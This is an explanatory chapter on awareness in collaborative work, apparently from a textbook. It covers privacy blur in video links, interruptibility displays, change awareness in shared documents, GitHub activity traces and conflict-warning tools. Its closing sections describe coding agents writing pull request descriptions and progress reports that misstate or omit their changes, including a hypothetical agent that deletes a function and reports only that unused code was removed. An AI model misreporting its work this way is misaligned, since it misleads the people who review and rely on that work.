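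Most participants could first tell who was there, what the person was doing and what they were wearing between levels 3 and 5, but only levels 1 and 2 made every scene unthreatening. The scene in which the person was working was the only one with a level that was both informative and unthreatening. Participants also tended not to feel confident about what they saw until the picture was another two or three levels clearer, and so revealed even more.

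Participants then imagined being the person on camera and chose how much to blur each scene. The median choice was level 6 for working and level 1 for changing clothes. Nine of the 20 rejected every blur level for the changing scene and chose to turn the camera off.

The two studies agree about ordinary work, and differ mainly because they used different scenes. In an office, colleagues usually need to know what someone is doing, and only details such as the words on a screen are private. Blur hides those details but leaves the activity visible. At home, the activity itself may be private, and a blur strong enough to hide a kiss will also hide whether someone is working.

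The later study also used sharper video, which its designers believe is why people recognised things at higher levels of blur than the students had. Some participants distrusted any camera pointed at them, however little of the picture it was supposed to send. Neustaedter and colleagues therefore doubted that people would accept the shadow view either, though they did not test it and agreed that in principle it would have hidden the risky parts of their scenes. Boyle's doctoral thesis (2005) similarly concluded that neither blur nor mosaic filters balance awareness and privacy when the risk is high.

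### Showing that someone is busy

People don't need a picture of a colleague to decide whether to call now. Dabbish and Kraut (2004), in *Controlling Interruptions*, tested whether showing a partner's workload leads people to interrupt at better times. They put 33 pairs in separate rooms. In each pair, an "asker" tried to identify a picture as it was slowly uncovered, and could send yes-or-no questions to a "helper" who had the complete picture. The helper was playing a video game, moving a stretcher to catch people jumping from a burning building. Each question covered the game for at least five seconds, causing the helper to miss one jumper on average.

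Each asker played some rounds with no information about the helper's game, some with icons showing how many jumpers were on the helper's screen, and some with a live copy of that screen. Some askers were told that they and the helper were a team and would be rewarded for their average score. The others were rewarded only for their own score. Both groups earned more by guessing quickly, so waiting for a quiet moment could cost them money.

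Dabbish and Kraut (2008), in *Awareness Displays and Social Motivation for Coordinating Communication*, give the results for each group.

| What the asker saw | Jumpers saved, shared reward | Jumpers saved, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No workload display | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Icons | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| Live copy of the screen | 63.3% | 54.4% |

The displays significantly improved helpers' scores only when the askers shared the reward. Those askers waited until the helper had fewer jumpers to deal with, while askers who did not share it hardly changed their timing. Yet about 60% of askers in both groups said they had used the displays to time their questions, so people's reports of their own consideration for others are evidently a poor guide to their behavior.

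The 2008 paper also reports an earlier experiment, with 36 pairs, that makes the role of the reward less clear. The displays improved askers' timing even though the attempt to make some of them feel part of a team had largely failed. But those askers earned nothing extra for speed, so they lost little by waiting. People may need a shared reward mainly when being considerate means giving something up.

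The earlier experiment also shows why a simple display can be better than a full one. Helpers did equally well whether the asker had icons or a live copy of the game. But askers took an average of 121 seconds to identify a picture with the live copy, 105 with the icons and 110 with no display. They could learn most of what they needed from the number of jumpers. With the live copy, some devised elaborate rules, such as waiting until jumpers were high in the air. Either following these rules or watching all the movement slowed askers down.

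In the 2004 experiment, the live copy did not measurably slow the askers, but eye tracking showed that they spent 19.2% of their viewing time on it, compared with 15.6% on the icons. Helpers with team-minded askers saved slightly more jumpers with the live copy than with the icons, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dabbish and Kraut recommend the simpler display for work that needs constant attention. Someone editing a document can look away for a moment without missing anything, so a fuller display might do less harm there.

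### Estimating when someone can be interrupted

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues tried to estimate how interruptible people were from what was happening in their offices. They recorded 602 hours of video and sound in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked the administrators to rate how interruptible they were, from 1 to 5. They chose the most extreme rating, "highly non-interruptible", for 32% of the 672 prompts.

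The researchers had not yet built the sensors, so people watched the recordings and noted what sensors could have detected, such as whether anyone was talking, whether the door was open and whether the administrator was typing. Statistical models then used these notes to predict the ratings. For comparison, 40 people watched clips and made their own estimates.

| Method | Accuracy in picking out "highly non-interruptible" moments |
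|---|---|
| Always guessing that the person can be interrupted | 68.0% |
| A talk sensor alone | 75.9% |
| People watching the clips | 76.9% |
| Sensors that are easy to build | 79.2% |
| The best model, using any of the simulated sensors | 82.4% |

The easy sensors would detect talking, telephone use, typing and mouse movement, and the model could also use the time of day. These sensors would reveal much less than a video link, yet the model did at least as well with them as people watching video. Those people were strangers, though, and a colleague who knew that the administrator had a deadline that afternoon might have done better.

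Talking was such a useful clue partly because of how the researchers treated missing answers. On 54 occasions, an administrator heard the prompt but did not respond, usually because of a visitor or a phone call. The researchers counted all 54 as "highly non-interruptible", which is reasonable but favours a sensor that detects conversation. The 30 most informative measurements all concerned talking or the telephone. A system that relies on them might classify a programmer concentrating in silence as available.

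An accurate estimate can also have an unintended effect. Fogarty, Lai and Christensen designed a communication program that gave people information about their colleagues' situation (*Presence versus Availability*, 2004). According to Dabbish and Kraut (2008), IBM employees treated a sign that a colleague was extremely busy as an invitation to interrupt, presumably because it meant the colleague was at her desk.

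The people being called respond to the sign too. Teevan and Hehmeyer (2013), in *Understanding How the Projection of Availability State Impacts the Reception of Incoming Communication*, analysed 103,962 calls and found that people were more likely to answer when the system showed them as busy. A survey of users suggested that this was because callers hesitate to disturb someone who appears busy unless the matter is important, and recipients know this. The busy sign had become common ground, so recipients could infer before answering that a call made despite it was probably important.

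### Seeing who is watching

Some systems protect people by enforcing reciprocity, a rule that anyone who can see or hear you must also be visible or audible to you. This is normally true in a room, so people can apply the manners they already have. Hudson and Smith saw two problems with it. A home office would still become a public place, even if everyone else's office did too. And while glancing along a row of offices would disturb nobody in a real corridor, doing so through the system might change the display on every colleague's screen, which they compared to running down the hall while talking loudly.

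Boyle and colleagues built Nanana, an experimental video link that shows two people equally clear pictures of each other. The pictures sharpen as the two approach their cameras. If both are across the room, each sees only a coarse, slowly updating image. Either can block the picture by covering the lens with a hand, and the other then sees an image of a raised palm.

Many participants in the home study who were willing to use blurred video also wanted control over the camera. They asked to choose the room and the angle, and to see what the camera was sending. Neustaedter and Greenberg responded with a prototype that senses who is in a home office and gives colleagues less information if a family member walks in. A motor turns the camera, and its movement and sound help show whether the link is on. The system warns people before an automatic change reduces their privacy, so they can stop the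 change. Neustaedter and Greenberg had not yet formally evaluated the prototype in 2006.

Such controls matter most to people who did not choose the camera, such as a husband or guest who doesn't benefit from the video link but may still walk into view.

### When a manager is watching

Reciprocity protects people best when both sides have about the same to lose. An employee and her manager may see each other's status equally easily, but only the manager can discipline the other for being away. Boyle and colleagues expected only a minority of people to accept a video link to someone more distant, such as a supervisor. Neustaedter and colleagues add that employees may join a media space against their wishes because a manager expects it, in which case an off switch offers little protection.

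Information that helps colleagues coordinate can also be used to monitor them. A colleague may look at "When did Keith leave?" to decide whether to phone now or after lunch, while a manager could use several weeks of the same pictures as an attendance record. Hudson and Smith suggested keyboard and mouse activity as one way to decide whose face should appear in the group photograph, and employers now use such activity to measure work.

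In December 2024, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its employees excessively. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted someone as inactive after as little as three minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement. Employees who did not justify or make up the time could lose pay. The CNIL objected that people may be working when they are in a meeting or on the phone. The same software could have misclassified Fogarty's administrators, who were often least interruptible when they were talking.

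Counting activity this way can also make it an unreliable guide for colleagues. An employee who will lose pay for appearing idle has a reason to keep moving the mouse, and if she does, her status no longer shows whether she is free to talk.

In France, European data protection rules require workplace monitoring to be proportionate to its purpose, even if employees have been told about it. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls, but the law sets no general limit on how much they monitor. The European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Hudson and Smith had included a colleague's bad mood among the things people in a shared office can usually tell.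 A colleague may still notice it on a video call, but an employer in the EU generally may not use AI to detect it.

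## Documents changed while one was away: change awareness

Change awareness is knowing what collaborators did to a shared document while one was away. The system called "When did Keith leave?" could show a colleague when Keith had gone home, but not what he had done to their shared report that afternoon.

A single missed change can cause a lot of trouble. *A Framework for Asynchronous Change Awareness in Collaboratively-Constructed Documents* (Tam and Greenberg, 2004) describes a case from Canmore, a small Canadian town whose administrative office negotiated a housing development by exchanging plans with the developers. One version added a gate on the main entrance road. The gate was a small mark on a complex drawing with many other changes, and the office approved the plan without noticing it. Once the gate was in place, it made the front page of the local newspaper because townspeople felt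 it created a private enclave. The developers said they had told a member of staff about the gate, but if so, the information never reached the people who approved the plan.

### Six questions and three views

A returning collaborator first wants to know whether anything has changed. Tam and Greenberg (2006), in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, argue that finding out should take almost no effort. They sort the details of changes under six questions, extending Gutwin and Greenberg's short list of what people know about past events, which already covered five of them.

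| Question | In Gutwin and Greenberg's list | Added by Tam and Greenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | Where a person has been | Where people looked and where they changed things |
| Who? | Who was present, and when | Who made each change and who has seen it |
| What? | What a person has been doing | What changed in each object or area |
| How? | How an action happened and how an object reached its present state | The steps in between, as distinct from the net result |
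| When? | When an event happened | The order of the changes |
| Why? | Nothing | The reasoning behind a change and the impulse that prompted it |

People can ask these questions from three points of view. In an artifact-based view, they ask what has happened to a particular object, such as a paragraph or a drawing of a gate. In a person-based view, they ask what a particular colleague did. In a workspace-based view, they ask what has happened in a particular place, such as the budget chapter or one corner of a plan. A system can use the same stored edits to answer all three kinds of question, but a display that suits one may be awkward for the others.

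Tam and Greenberg include a record of who has read a change, partly because a colleague who has read it and not objected may have accepted it. Assuming this is risky, as one of Cramton's student teams discovered when it mistook silence for consent.

### Forty edits in two days

An invented example shows how much a returning author can learn from different displays. Ana, Ben and a third author, Carla, are now writing a ten-page plan for a branch library. While Ben is away on Monday and Tuesday, Ana and Carla make 40 edits.

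On Monday, the builder phones Carla to say that the lift will not pass inspection until August. Carla tells Ana across the desk, then moves the opening from May to September, changing the date in three places, and cuts the first-year budget from £60,000 to £40,000. Ana moves the staffing section from page 8 to page 3 and reduces the number of assistants in it from four to two. She also deletes a paragraph promising Sunday opening, which Carla restores on Tuesday. The other 32 edits, 20 by Ana and 12 by Carla, correct spelling, punctuation and wording.

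| What Ben looks at | What he learns | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A plain comparison of the old and new versions | What is different, and where | Who made each change, when and why |
| A replay of all 40 edits | How the plan changed step by step, including the loss and return of the Sunday paragraph | Why, and also who if the replay doesn't name the authors |
| Coloured marks in the margin | Where the changes are and who made them | What the text was before, when it changed and why |
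| A list by author | Who did what: 23 edits by Ana, 17 by Carla | Why, and how the two authors' edits are connected |
| A short note from Carla | Why the opening, budget and staffing changed | Exactly where the changes are, and whether she left any out |

The comparison may not show Ben that the staffing section has moved. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, points out that methods that only match strings of text often fail to detect moved text. Ben may therefore see one whole section deleted on page 8 and another added on page 3. The reduction from four assistants to two, which he would most want to know about, would then look like any other line of new text.

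Listing the edits by author separates ones that belong together. The new dates and budget appear under Carla's name and the staff cut under Ana's, although all five edits followed from the same phone call.

Carla also overlooked a fourth mention of May, on page 9. None of the displays will mark it, because nothing there has changed. Ben is much more likely to look for it if he knows that the opening has been delayed than if he has only seen a few changed dates among corrected commas.

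### Why reasons are the hardest to recover

Software can store the text, time, place and author of every edit, but the phone call left no trace in the file. Tam and Greenberg also considered inferring a purpose from edits made close together in place or time. They warned that this often fails because people mix steps towards several goals, as Ana and Carla did. Some changes are also accidental, so they have no purpose to infer.

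The reasons for a change often depend on expertise, group priorities and ways of working that nobody writes down. Tam and Greenberg therefore expected authors to supply most of the explanations themselves, and also because the computers of 2006 had limited intelligence. This second reason is weaker now, since a language model can make a good guess at many of the reasons for changes, but it cannot learn about the lift from a file that doesn't mention it.

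Wikipedia editors can leave a short summary with each edit, which gives some idea of how often people explain their changes. In *Edisum*, Šakota, Johnson and colleagues (2024) examined 100 edits from August 2023, and two of the researchers classified every summary. In the table, the lower figure counts cases on which both agreed, and the higher figure counts cases that at least one identified.

| Edits out of 100 | What changed | Why it changed |
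|---|---|---|
| The editor's summary explained it | 75–86 | 26–46 |
| A language model could explain it from the text comparison alone | 96–99 | 8–28 |

The second row records the researchers' judgement, not a test of a model, and they agreed less about reasons than about descriptions. Still, the gap between the columns is large. When the researchers later used a model to generate summaries, they told it to describe only what had changed, because the reason for a change was often too hard to infer.

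Writing with a language model may leave more of a trace. *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026) describes a shared editor that keeps a writer's instructions to the model beside the resulting text. Depending on the version, co-authors see only where someone used AI, the instructions as well, or the whole exchange as it happens. If Ana had asked a model to revise the staffing for a September opening, Ben could have read part of her reason, but he would have learned little from an instruction to "shorten this".

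### Choosing what to show

Designers must first decide how far back a comparison should go. The obvious starting point, the version each reader last saw, can hide changes. If Ben opened the plan on his phone for ten seconds on Monday and the software counted this as a visit, it would hide everything Carla did that morning. Tam and Greenberg's drawing program, PastDraw, let viewers accept changes one by one and stopped displaying those they had accepted. This is safer but takes more work. It would make sense for an office like Canmore's to compare each plan with the last one that staff had thoroughly checked, because a comparison with the previous draft would show the gate only once.

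Small edits also need to be grouped. Lan and colleagues note that small units of text are easier to match with a single purpose, while large ones can mix several. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) proposes organising changes by the claims they affect and keeping a log that separates changes in knowledge from changes in wording. Ben would then see one entry for the September opening instead of three altered dates. The method is for software that updates a document from other sources, so the claims are available before the editing starts. It is harder to work out the claims from edits two people have already made.

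The number of characters an edit changes is a poor guide to its importance, as the gate example shows. Flexible Diff, a program from 1992, let users hide differences below a chosen size. That would hide the comma changes from Ben, but it might also hide the change from "four" to "two". Many classification schemes in Lan and colleagues' survey instead separate surface corrections from changes in meaning. Ben could then read only the changes in meaning, about eight edits.

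Readers may also care who made a change, but it is less clear whose changes they want to see first. In 2004, Tam and Greenberg cited the Flexible Diff paper as saying that readers are more interested in changes by co-authors they have known for a long time. In 2006, they cited the same paper for the opposite claim, that readers may be more interested in changes by less trustworthy co-authors. The later version makes sense for a reader checking for mistakes, while the earlier one might fit a reader hoping to learn from an experienced colleague.

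Finally, people sometimes undo a change after making it. Tam and Greenberg contrast a newspaper editor, who wants the finished article and has no time for the reporter's drafts, with a graphic artist, who may want to see every step that produced an effect. For most readers of a plan, it seems reasonable to hide a phrase that its author tried and then deleted. The Sunday paragraph is different because one author reversed another's decision. The text is back where it started, but Ben should probably know that his colleagues disagree before he discusses opening hours with anyone.

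### What the framework rests on

Tam and Greenberg developed the framework from Gutwin's earlier work and from their difficulties with PastDraw, a program that marked changed objects with colours and labels and could replay their history. After completing an early version of PastDraw, they felt that something was wrong but couldn't say what, so they stopped work and wrote the framework.

When they applied it to PastDraw, they found the program "woefully inadequate". It mostly showed what had happened to individual objects, which made it hard to follow a person's work or a larger change. The replay included every trivial edit and did not show who made each one. Authors could explain their changes in notes, but viewers saw a note only when they moved the pointer over the object.

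This exercise suggests that the framework can help designers find omissions. It doesn't show that fixing those omissions helps people catch up faster or miss less, and Tam and Greenberg acknowledge that the framework is "not formally validated". They had no experiment comparable to the radar-view one. They also claim that highlighting changes in a diagram helps people find them faster and with fewer errors, but they offer no measurements, only a 30-second exercise for readers to try on colleagues.

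The evidence that people need such help is better. TeamWave Workplace was a commercial system of virtual rooms where people could leave documents for each other. An evaluation found that its main usability problem was the difficulty of knowing whether anything had changed. Users had to log in, go to each room and look around, so they visited too rarely and missed changes even when they did. They became reluctant to leave urgent information there and used email to work around the problem. (Greenberg had helped to develop the rooms idea and was also an author of the paper that reported the evaluation.)

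### Catching up from a model's summary

A language model can now write the note that Carla may not have had time for. Šakota and colleagues found that commercial models already wrote better edit summaries than Wikipedia's human editors. A model given only the two versions of the library plan could probably describe the new date, budget and staffing well. If Ben asked it why the opening had moved, it might give a plausible answer, such as that the team needed longer to recruit, and he would have no particular reason to doubt it.

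People often give their reasons aloud in meetings, but a summary can leave them out. For *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (2023; journal version 2025), Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues asked seven Microsoft workers to read automatic recaps of meetings they had attended. One version listed key points and tasks, and a participant whose group had debated which dataset to use found "no notes about any of that discussion" in it. A longer version, divided into chapters with the transcript underneath, made the reasoning easier to follow, but tasks took longer to find.

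These readers could spot the omission because they had been at the meeting. Someone who had missed it would have seen only a tidy list of decisions. Six of the seven also found some of the points irrelevant to them. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) identify irrelevant content as a general difficulty, along with omissions and invented content. What matters in a meeting depends on the reader, so they had a model answer nine questions about the reader's goals and knowledge before choosing what to include. The summaries then fitted the reader's goals and knowledge better by about one point on a five-point scale. GPT-4o both wrote the summaries and scored them. Its ratings had agreed well with people's, but it is now an old model.

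Even the name beside a task can be wrong when software records who agreed to do it. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on 238 artificial meetings for which they knew exactly who had agreed to do what. A system using GPT-5.5 gave 49% of tasks to the right person from the audio alone, and 69% when it also had voice samples, staff names, slides and emails. In one case, the system called Devon Ashby "Bevan", then "Devin" when it had its own notes from earlier meetings, and gave the correct name only with the full set of materials.

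A system using Gemini improved from 7% to 63%, but the researchers scored it more strictly, so its figures can't be compared with the other set. The researchers, who work for the meeting software company Otter, warn that the results may not hold for real recordings. The improvement still makes sense, because the extra material supplied some of the common ground that colleagues around a table have from knowing each other's voices and the names of their projects.

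Group chats pose a similar problem. *GroupMemBench* (2026) includes a case in which software shortened messages so that an AI agent could search them later. The software reduced several unrelated messages to almost the same topic label, losing who had made a request, what they wanted and which teams it concerned. The agent then named the wrong teams. The shortened messages were written for an agent's memory rather than as a summary for people, but a person relying on them would have lacked the same information.

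Summaries can also make a group seem more united than it is. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. A summary of the library plan could easily omit a disagreement between two co-authors too, though that is a much smaller matter.

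### Whether readers return to the source

Readers could catch some of these errors by checking the original. Two of Asthana and colleagues' seven participants opened the few lines of transcript behind an unclear point, and three others asked for the full transcript or a link to the video. But all seven were trying out a prototype while researchers questioned them, which may have made them unusually thorough.

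People searching the web rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults, who clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. The difference between searching with and without summaries was much smaller in an academic search engine, where users have more reason to read the originals. The 30 participants in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) opened an average of 3.8 results with AI summaries and 4.7 without. Individual behaviour varied widely, so this is weak evidence that the summaries discouraged reading. Participants seldom expanded the summaries beyond the first four lines.

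Researchers also cannot rely on people to report accurately whether they check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants who said they verified a model's output completely accepted its summaries uncritically.

None of these studies followed colleagues returning to shared work, who may have more at stake than someone searching the web but may also be in a hurry. *Since U Been Gone* (2025) studied people catching up during virtual-reality meetings. With a summary, they felt less time pressure than with a full transcript and used the text panel 20 times on average instead of about 35. They spent most of their time looking at the other people's avatars. That helps someone trying to rejoin a conversation, whereas reading the whole transcript would get in the way. Several participants wanted to be able to switch between the summary and the transcript.

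Better links can encourage readers to check sources. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers opened research papers more often when they could unfold the evidence behind a citation step by step than when they had an ordinary cited answer and a chatbot. *Grounding Collaborative Agents in Group Cognition* (2026) applies a similar idea to teamwork. Its instructions for briefing a teammate require the model to attribute each claim to a speaker, cite the original messages, and include separate sections for disagreements and gaps in common ground.

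With a brief like that, Ben could find out about the lift if Carla had mentioned it in a message. But she told Ana across the desk, so he would have to ask one of them.

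## GitHub: reading intentions from activity traces

Ben knows Carla and can ask her why the opening has moved, but programmers who share code online often have to interpret changes made by strangers. On GitHub, a website where people store and develop software, they have more information than Ben had. The site keeps a public history of nearly everything people do to open projects. This history consists of activity traces, records that the work produces without anyone having to write a report.

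### What the site records

Each project keeps its files in a repository. Programmers save their changes to the files as commits, each of which records the altered lines, the author, the time and a short message. People without permission to commit to a project can make their own copy, called a fork, and change that. They can then send the owner a pull request, a request to merge their changes into the original. The owner may accept it, reject it, discuss it or leave it unanswered.

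An issue is a public note that reports a bug or requests a change. Someone who finds that a calendar program fails on leap days can open an issue, or can fork the program, fix the bug and send a pull request. Users who follow a person or watch a project receive a running list of that person's or project's activity.

A commit resembles feedthrough, but it also has a name and a date on it, and it is still there years later.

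### From a cue to a decision

Dabbish, Stuart and colleagues interviewed 24 GitHub users for *Social Coding in GitHub* (2012) to find out what people learn from these activity traces. Thirteen were heavy users, with more than 80 people watching at least one of their projects, and eleven were lighter users. Each walked the interviewer through a recent session on the site and explained how they interpreted the information on the screen.

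| What users saw | What they inferred | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Many recent commits by one person | That person is committed to the project | Send them tasks, let them commit directly, or even hand over the project |
| Recent commits to a project | Somebody still maintains it | Consider relying on it or contributing |
| A series of commits in someone's fork | What that person is trying to achieve | Ask for the change, or suggest improvements |
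| Who had changed a particular file | Who understands that part of the code | Decide whom to ask |
| Many watchers and forks | The project is useful and probably good | Look more closely, or contribute because many people will benefit |
| A change to a file their own project uses | Their own code may break | Contact the author, join the discussion or fix the problem |

One owner saw from a fork that somebody was trying to run his project with the newest version of Rails, a toolkit for building websites. He didn't know whether the two would work together, so he checked, although the user had not reported a problem or asked for anything. Another owner looked through the forks of his project for promising changes and wrote to their authors, "Hey are you planning on sending that back". He would also give his opinion of the change and suggest edits.

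The order of commits mattered as well as their number. "Commits tell a story," one user said, meaning that a series of them shows where the author wants to take the code, which a single changed line rarely does. If the commits were linked to an issue, the reader could also see which complaint had prompted them.

People used the same records to decide what to depend on. Most programs use code from other projects, and a change in one of those can stop them working. One interviewee said that a faulty release of his project could halt development at a well-known website for a day, so the website's engineers watched his changes. They could object to a change while its author was still discussing it. Users also judged how an owner treated outsiders, and took a long list of unanswered pull requests as a sign that the owner ignored offers of help.

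These interviews are good evidence of how people reason and act, but Dabbish and colleagues did not check whether the inferences were correct. An owner who promotes a prolific contributor may be right about that person's commitment, or the contributor may have had an unusual amount of free time that month.

### Sizing up a stranger

In *Impression Formation in Online Peer Production* (2013), Marlow, Dabbish and Herbsleb interviewed 18 project owners who regularly received code from strangers, and asked them how they judged the senders.

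Owners who looked at a contributor's profile quickly classed the person as a complete newcomer, a novice or a competent peer. An empty profile meant a newcomer, or someone who had joined only to complain. One owner took a contributor for a novice because the contributor had chosen a database the owner considered badly designed. Another was impressed by a list of difficult programming languages. Owners also read old discussions to see whether someone was helpful or arrogant, and one explained, "I want to know you before I help you."

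Marlow and colleagues then examined ten pull requests from strangers, of which the owners had accepted five. Small fixes that were easy to check needed little discussion, whoever had sent them. The sender mattered more when the value of the code was uncertain, because owners then weighed the work of correcting it against the chance of gaining a regular contributor. One owner discovered that a messy contribution was the sender's first and made a point of being friendly, but still didn't accept the code.

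In four of the ten cases, the owner formed an opinion without first looking at the profile, and in three of those he assumed the sender was inexperienced. One owner described the sender as "kind of a junior level experience guy". By chance, Marlow and colleagues had also interviewed this sender, who had been a professional programmer for more than ten years and owned a popular project.

The information that might have corrected this mistake was public and one click away, but owners often skipped it because profiles took too long to read. Reading them would not always have helped either, since an expert who has done all her work inside a company may have an empty profile. The activity list also showed only recent events, so owners could judge a person's whole character by one bad-tempered comment.

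Ten cases cannot show how much such impressions matter in general. A later statistical analysis covered 659,501 closed pull requests, 72% of them accepted, from 12,482 projects active in July 2013. It estimated how much each signal changed the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) with the other signals held constant.

| Signal | Odds multiplied by | Resulting chance of acceptance |
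|---|---|---|
| Sender follows the person who closed the request | 2.87 | 92% |
| Sender already has permission to commit | 1.64 | 87% |
| Sender has been more active in the project* | 1.36 | 84% |
| Sender has more followers* | 1.18 | 82% |
| Request includes tests of the code | 1.17 | 82% |
| Request changes more lines* | 0.74 | 74% |
| Project is more popular* | 0.65 | 72% |
| Request attracts more comments* | 0.45 | 64% |

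The last column applies each multiplier separately to a starting chance of 80%. That starting chance is the model's estimate for a request with average counts and no tests, from someone who has no permission to commit and doesn't follow the person deciding. For counts, marked with an asterisk, the multiplier compares a value one standard deviation above average, on a logarithmic scale, with the average.

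Knowing the right person appears to help far more than including tests. But the data on who followed whom are from July 2013, after the decisions, so some contributors may have started following an owner because the owner had accepted their code. Those who followed an owner may also have already known the owner and what the project needed. The decisions are less likely to have affected the figures for tests and size, because those were settled beforehand. Long discussions were probably more a symptom of doubtful code than a cause of rejection, and they counted less against people who had already been active in the project.

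### Seeing a conflict before it happens

All these traces show changes that somebody has already shared. Before sharing, programmers work in private copies, which protect them from each other's unfinished changes but also hide those changes. Two people can spend an afternoon rewriting the same function, and the second to merge finds out only then.

*FASTDash* (Biehl, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2007) describes a dashboard that maps a team's code and shows which files each person has checked out or is looking at, and which parts they are changing. Programmers can add notes to it. The dashboard is much like the radar view in the pipeline experiment, but it shows files instead of pipes.

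Seeing who is in which file helps with direct conflicts, in which two people change the same file. Indirect conflicts are harder to spot because the changes are in different files. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Workspace Awareness in Software Configuration Management Systems* (Sarma, van der Hoek and Redmiles, 2007) describes Palantír, a tool that analyses code to find both kinds of conflict, and reports tests of it with students. In the paper's example, Ellen deletes a function from the file for addresses while Pete is writing credit card code that uses it. Pete's list of files shows a blue triangle on any file that someone else is changing, and a red one on any file involved in an indirect conflict. He can open a panel that explains the problem, and contact Ellen before either of them has finished.

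Each student worked on a small program with two teammates. The researchers played the teammates over instant message and made some of their changes clash with the student's. In the first experiment, three students used Palantír and three had no warnings. In the second, all eight students could see direct conflicts. Four also got warnings of indirect conflicts, while the other four had diagrams of how the files depended on each other.

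| Indirect conflicts resolved | With warnings of them | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Second experiment | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

In the second experiment, the students without the extra warnings could see which files their teammates were changing and look up which other files depended on those, yet most still missed the conflicts. A designer who wants people to notice indirect conflicts should probably have the software detect them.

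Those who noticed a warning often messaged a teammate, put off the task or updated their own copy of the code. They took about as long overall as the others. But nobody had to fix the conflicts that remained at the end, so the comparison leaves out time that the unwarned students would have had to spend later. With only 14 students, and teammates who were always available to answer, the experiments don't show how much the warnings would save a real team. Sarma and colleagues also expected that the display might become hard to use in a very large project where many files change often. (Microsoft researchers later built a tool for projects of that size, which Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues (2021), in *ConE*, describe.)

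Students largely ignored direct-conflict warnings that appeared after they had finished a task. Sarma and colleagues attribute this to a convention that whoever submits second has to resolve the conflict. The convention can also encourage people to race. During eight weeks of observation at NASA, members of a software team hurried to finish so that they would not have to merge. A developer in that position might respond to a blue triangle by working faster instead of writing to a colleague. Askers in Dabbish and Kraut's experiment were similarly inconsiderate when they did not share the helper's reward.

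### Where the record misleads

The traces most often left out the reason for a change. Project owners often had a plan for the code that they had not written down, so contributors could not see that their work would conflict with it. One owner could tell that a change he received would cause serious trouble later, so he thanked the contributor and explained why it wouldn't work. Owners could not always see what a contributor was trying to do, and sometimes needed several rounds of comments to find out. Dabbish and colleagues concluded that people on GitHub started talking when the traces no longer gave them enough information. They could often work separately for a long time using only the traces, but had to talk once their plans affected each other.

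People also changed their behaviour because they knew others were watching. "It's like being on stage, you don't want to mess up," said one user, who took care to write clean code and snappy messages. Another made changes less often. A third experimented freely only in a project that few people followed. A tidy series of commits is easier to understand than a messy one. But such a series is no longer consequential communication, because the author has decided what to show and may have left out failed attempts from which a colleague could learn what not to try.

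Signs of approval are even easier to stage. Some users watched a friend's project to help promote it, and others followed people back to avoid offending them. A mention on a popular news site could also bring a project many watchers. The number of watchers therefore measures publicity and friendship as well as quality. Owners were also reluctant to reject a long-standing contributor's code in public, so an accepted pull request may partly reflect politeness.

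The volume of activity is another problem. Owners of the most popular projects dealt with many pull requests a day, and someone who watches several busy projects receives far more updates than they can read. Users coped by looking at commits that had comments, which they took to be important or controversial. This works well when somebody has already spotted the problem, but a small, harmful change that nobody has commented on looks the same as hundreds of harmless ones, as the new gate did on the plans in Canmore.

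### When an agent does the work

Coding agents can now write commits, tests and pull requests, which weakens inferences about a person's effort more than the other inferences. One of the 2012 interviewees admired a prolific contributor as "a machine" who kept turning out code. His admiration made sense because code took time to write, so anyone who wrote that much must have cared about the project. An agent can produce a long series of commits while its user is doing something else. An owner who gives that user permission to commit because of a busy month has learned little about whether the user understands the code or will stay to maintain it.

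Evidence of care weakens in the same way. Owners took tests as a sign that a contributor had been thorough. Tests written by an agent are still useful if they check the right things, but they don't show that a person thought about what could go wrong. A history of taking part in a project also used to be a fairly trustworthy sign, because a contributor could build one only by reporting faults and joining discussions, whereas following someone has always taken one click. Now that an agent can also report faults and reply to comments, a long history takes less effort to build, though an owner can still learn something from the quality of the earlier contributions.

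A pull request description also needs more caution when an agent wrote it. People can usually say what their code was for, even if it doesn't quite do it. An agent may have no information about the purpose beyond its instructions. It may also describe a change it never made or omit one it did make, which also happens in its final reports in coding sessions. The commit is more reliable about what changed, because GitHub records the altered lines regardless of the commit message. But checking the description against those lines takes up time that the description was supposed to save the owner.

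Owners may also have less reason to be patient. Some of the owners Marlow and colleagues interviewed put up with poor code because its author might learn and become a regular contributor. Comments on an agent's code can improve that pull request, but they improve the next one only if the user learns from them or changes the agent's instructions. An owner who can't tell whether a newcomer or an agent wrote the code doesn't know whether teaching is worth the effort. Refusing to teach anyone would discourage the newcomers the project needs.

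Inferences about the code itself remain more reliable. A project that depends on a changed file may break no matter who changed it, and a fork can still reveal an incompatibility the owner didn't know about. Palantír's warnings would be just as useful to Pete if an agent working for Ellen had deleted the function. But his next step was to ask Ellen what she was planning, and in that case she might not know the function was gone.

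## Coding agents' progress reports: what they leave out and overstate

Suppose Ellen asks an agent to tidy up the address code. While she is at lunch, the agent deletes the function that Pete's credit card code uses, then leaves her a message saying that it removed some unused code and that all the tests pass. This message is a progress report, an agent's own written account of what it did and what resulted, and it may be all Ellen reads before she accepts the work.

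Carla's note to Ben about the library plan could also have been incomplete, but she remembered the phone call behind her edits and Ben could ask her about it. If Ellen questions the agent, the same model that wrote the report will answer, and it might not check the records first.

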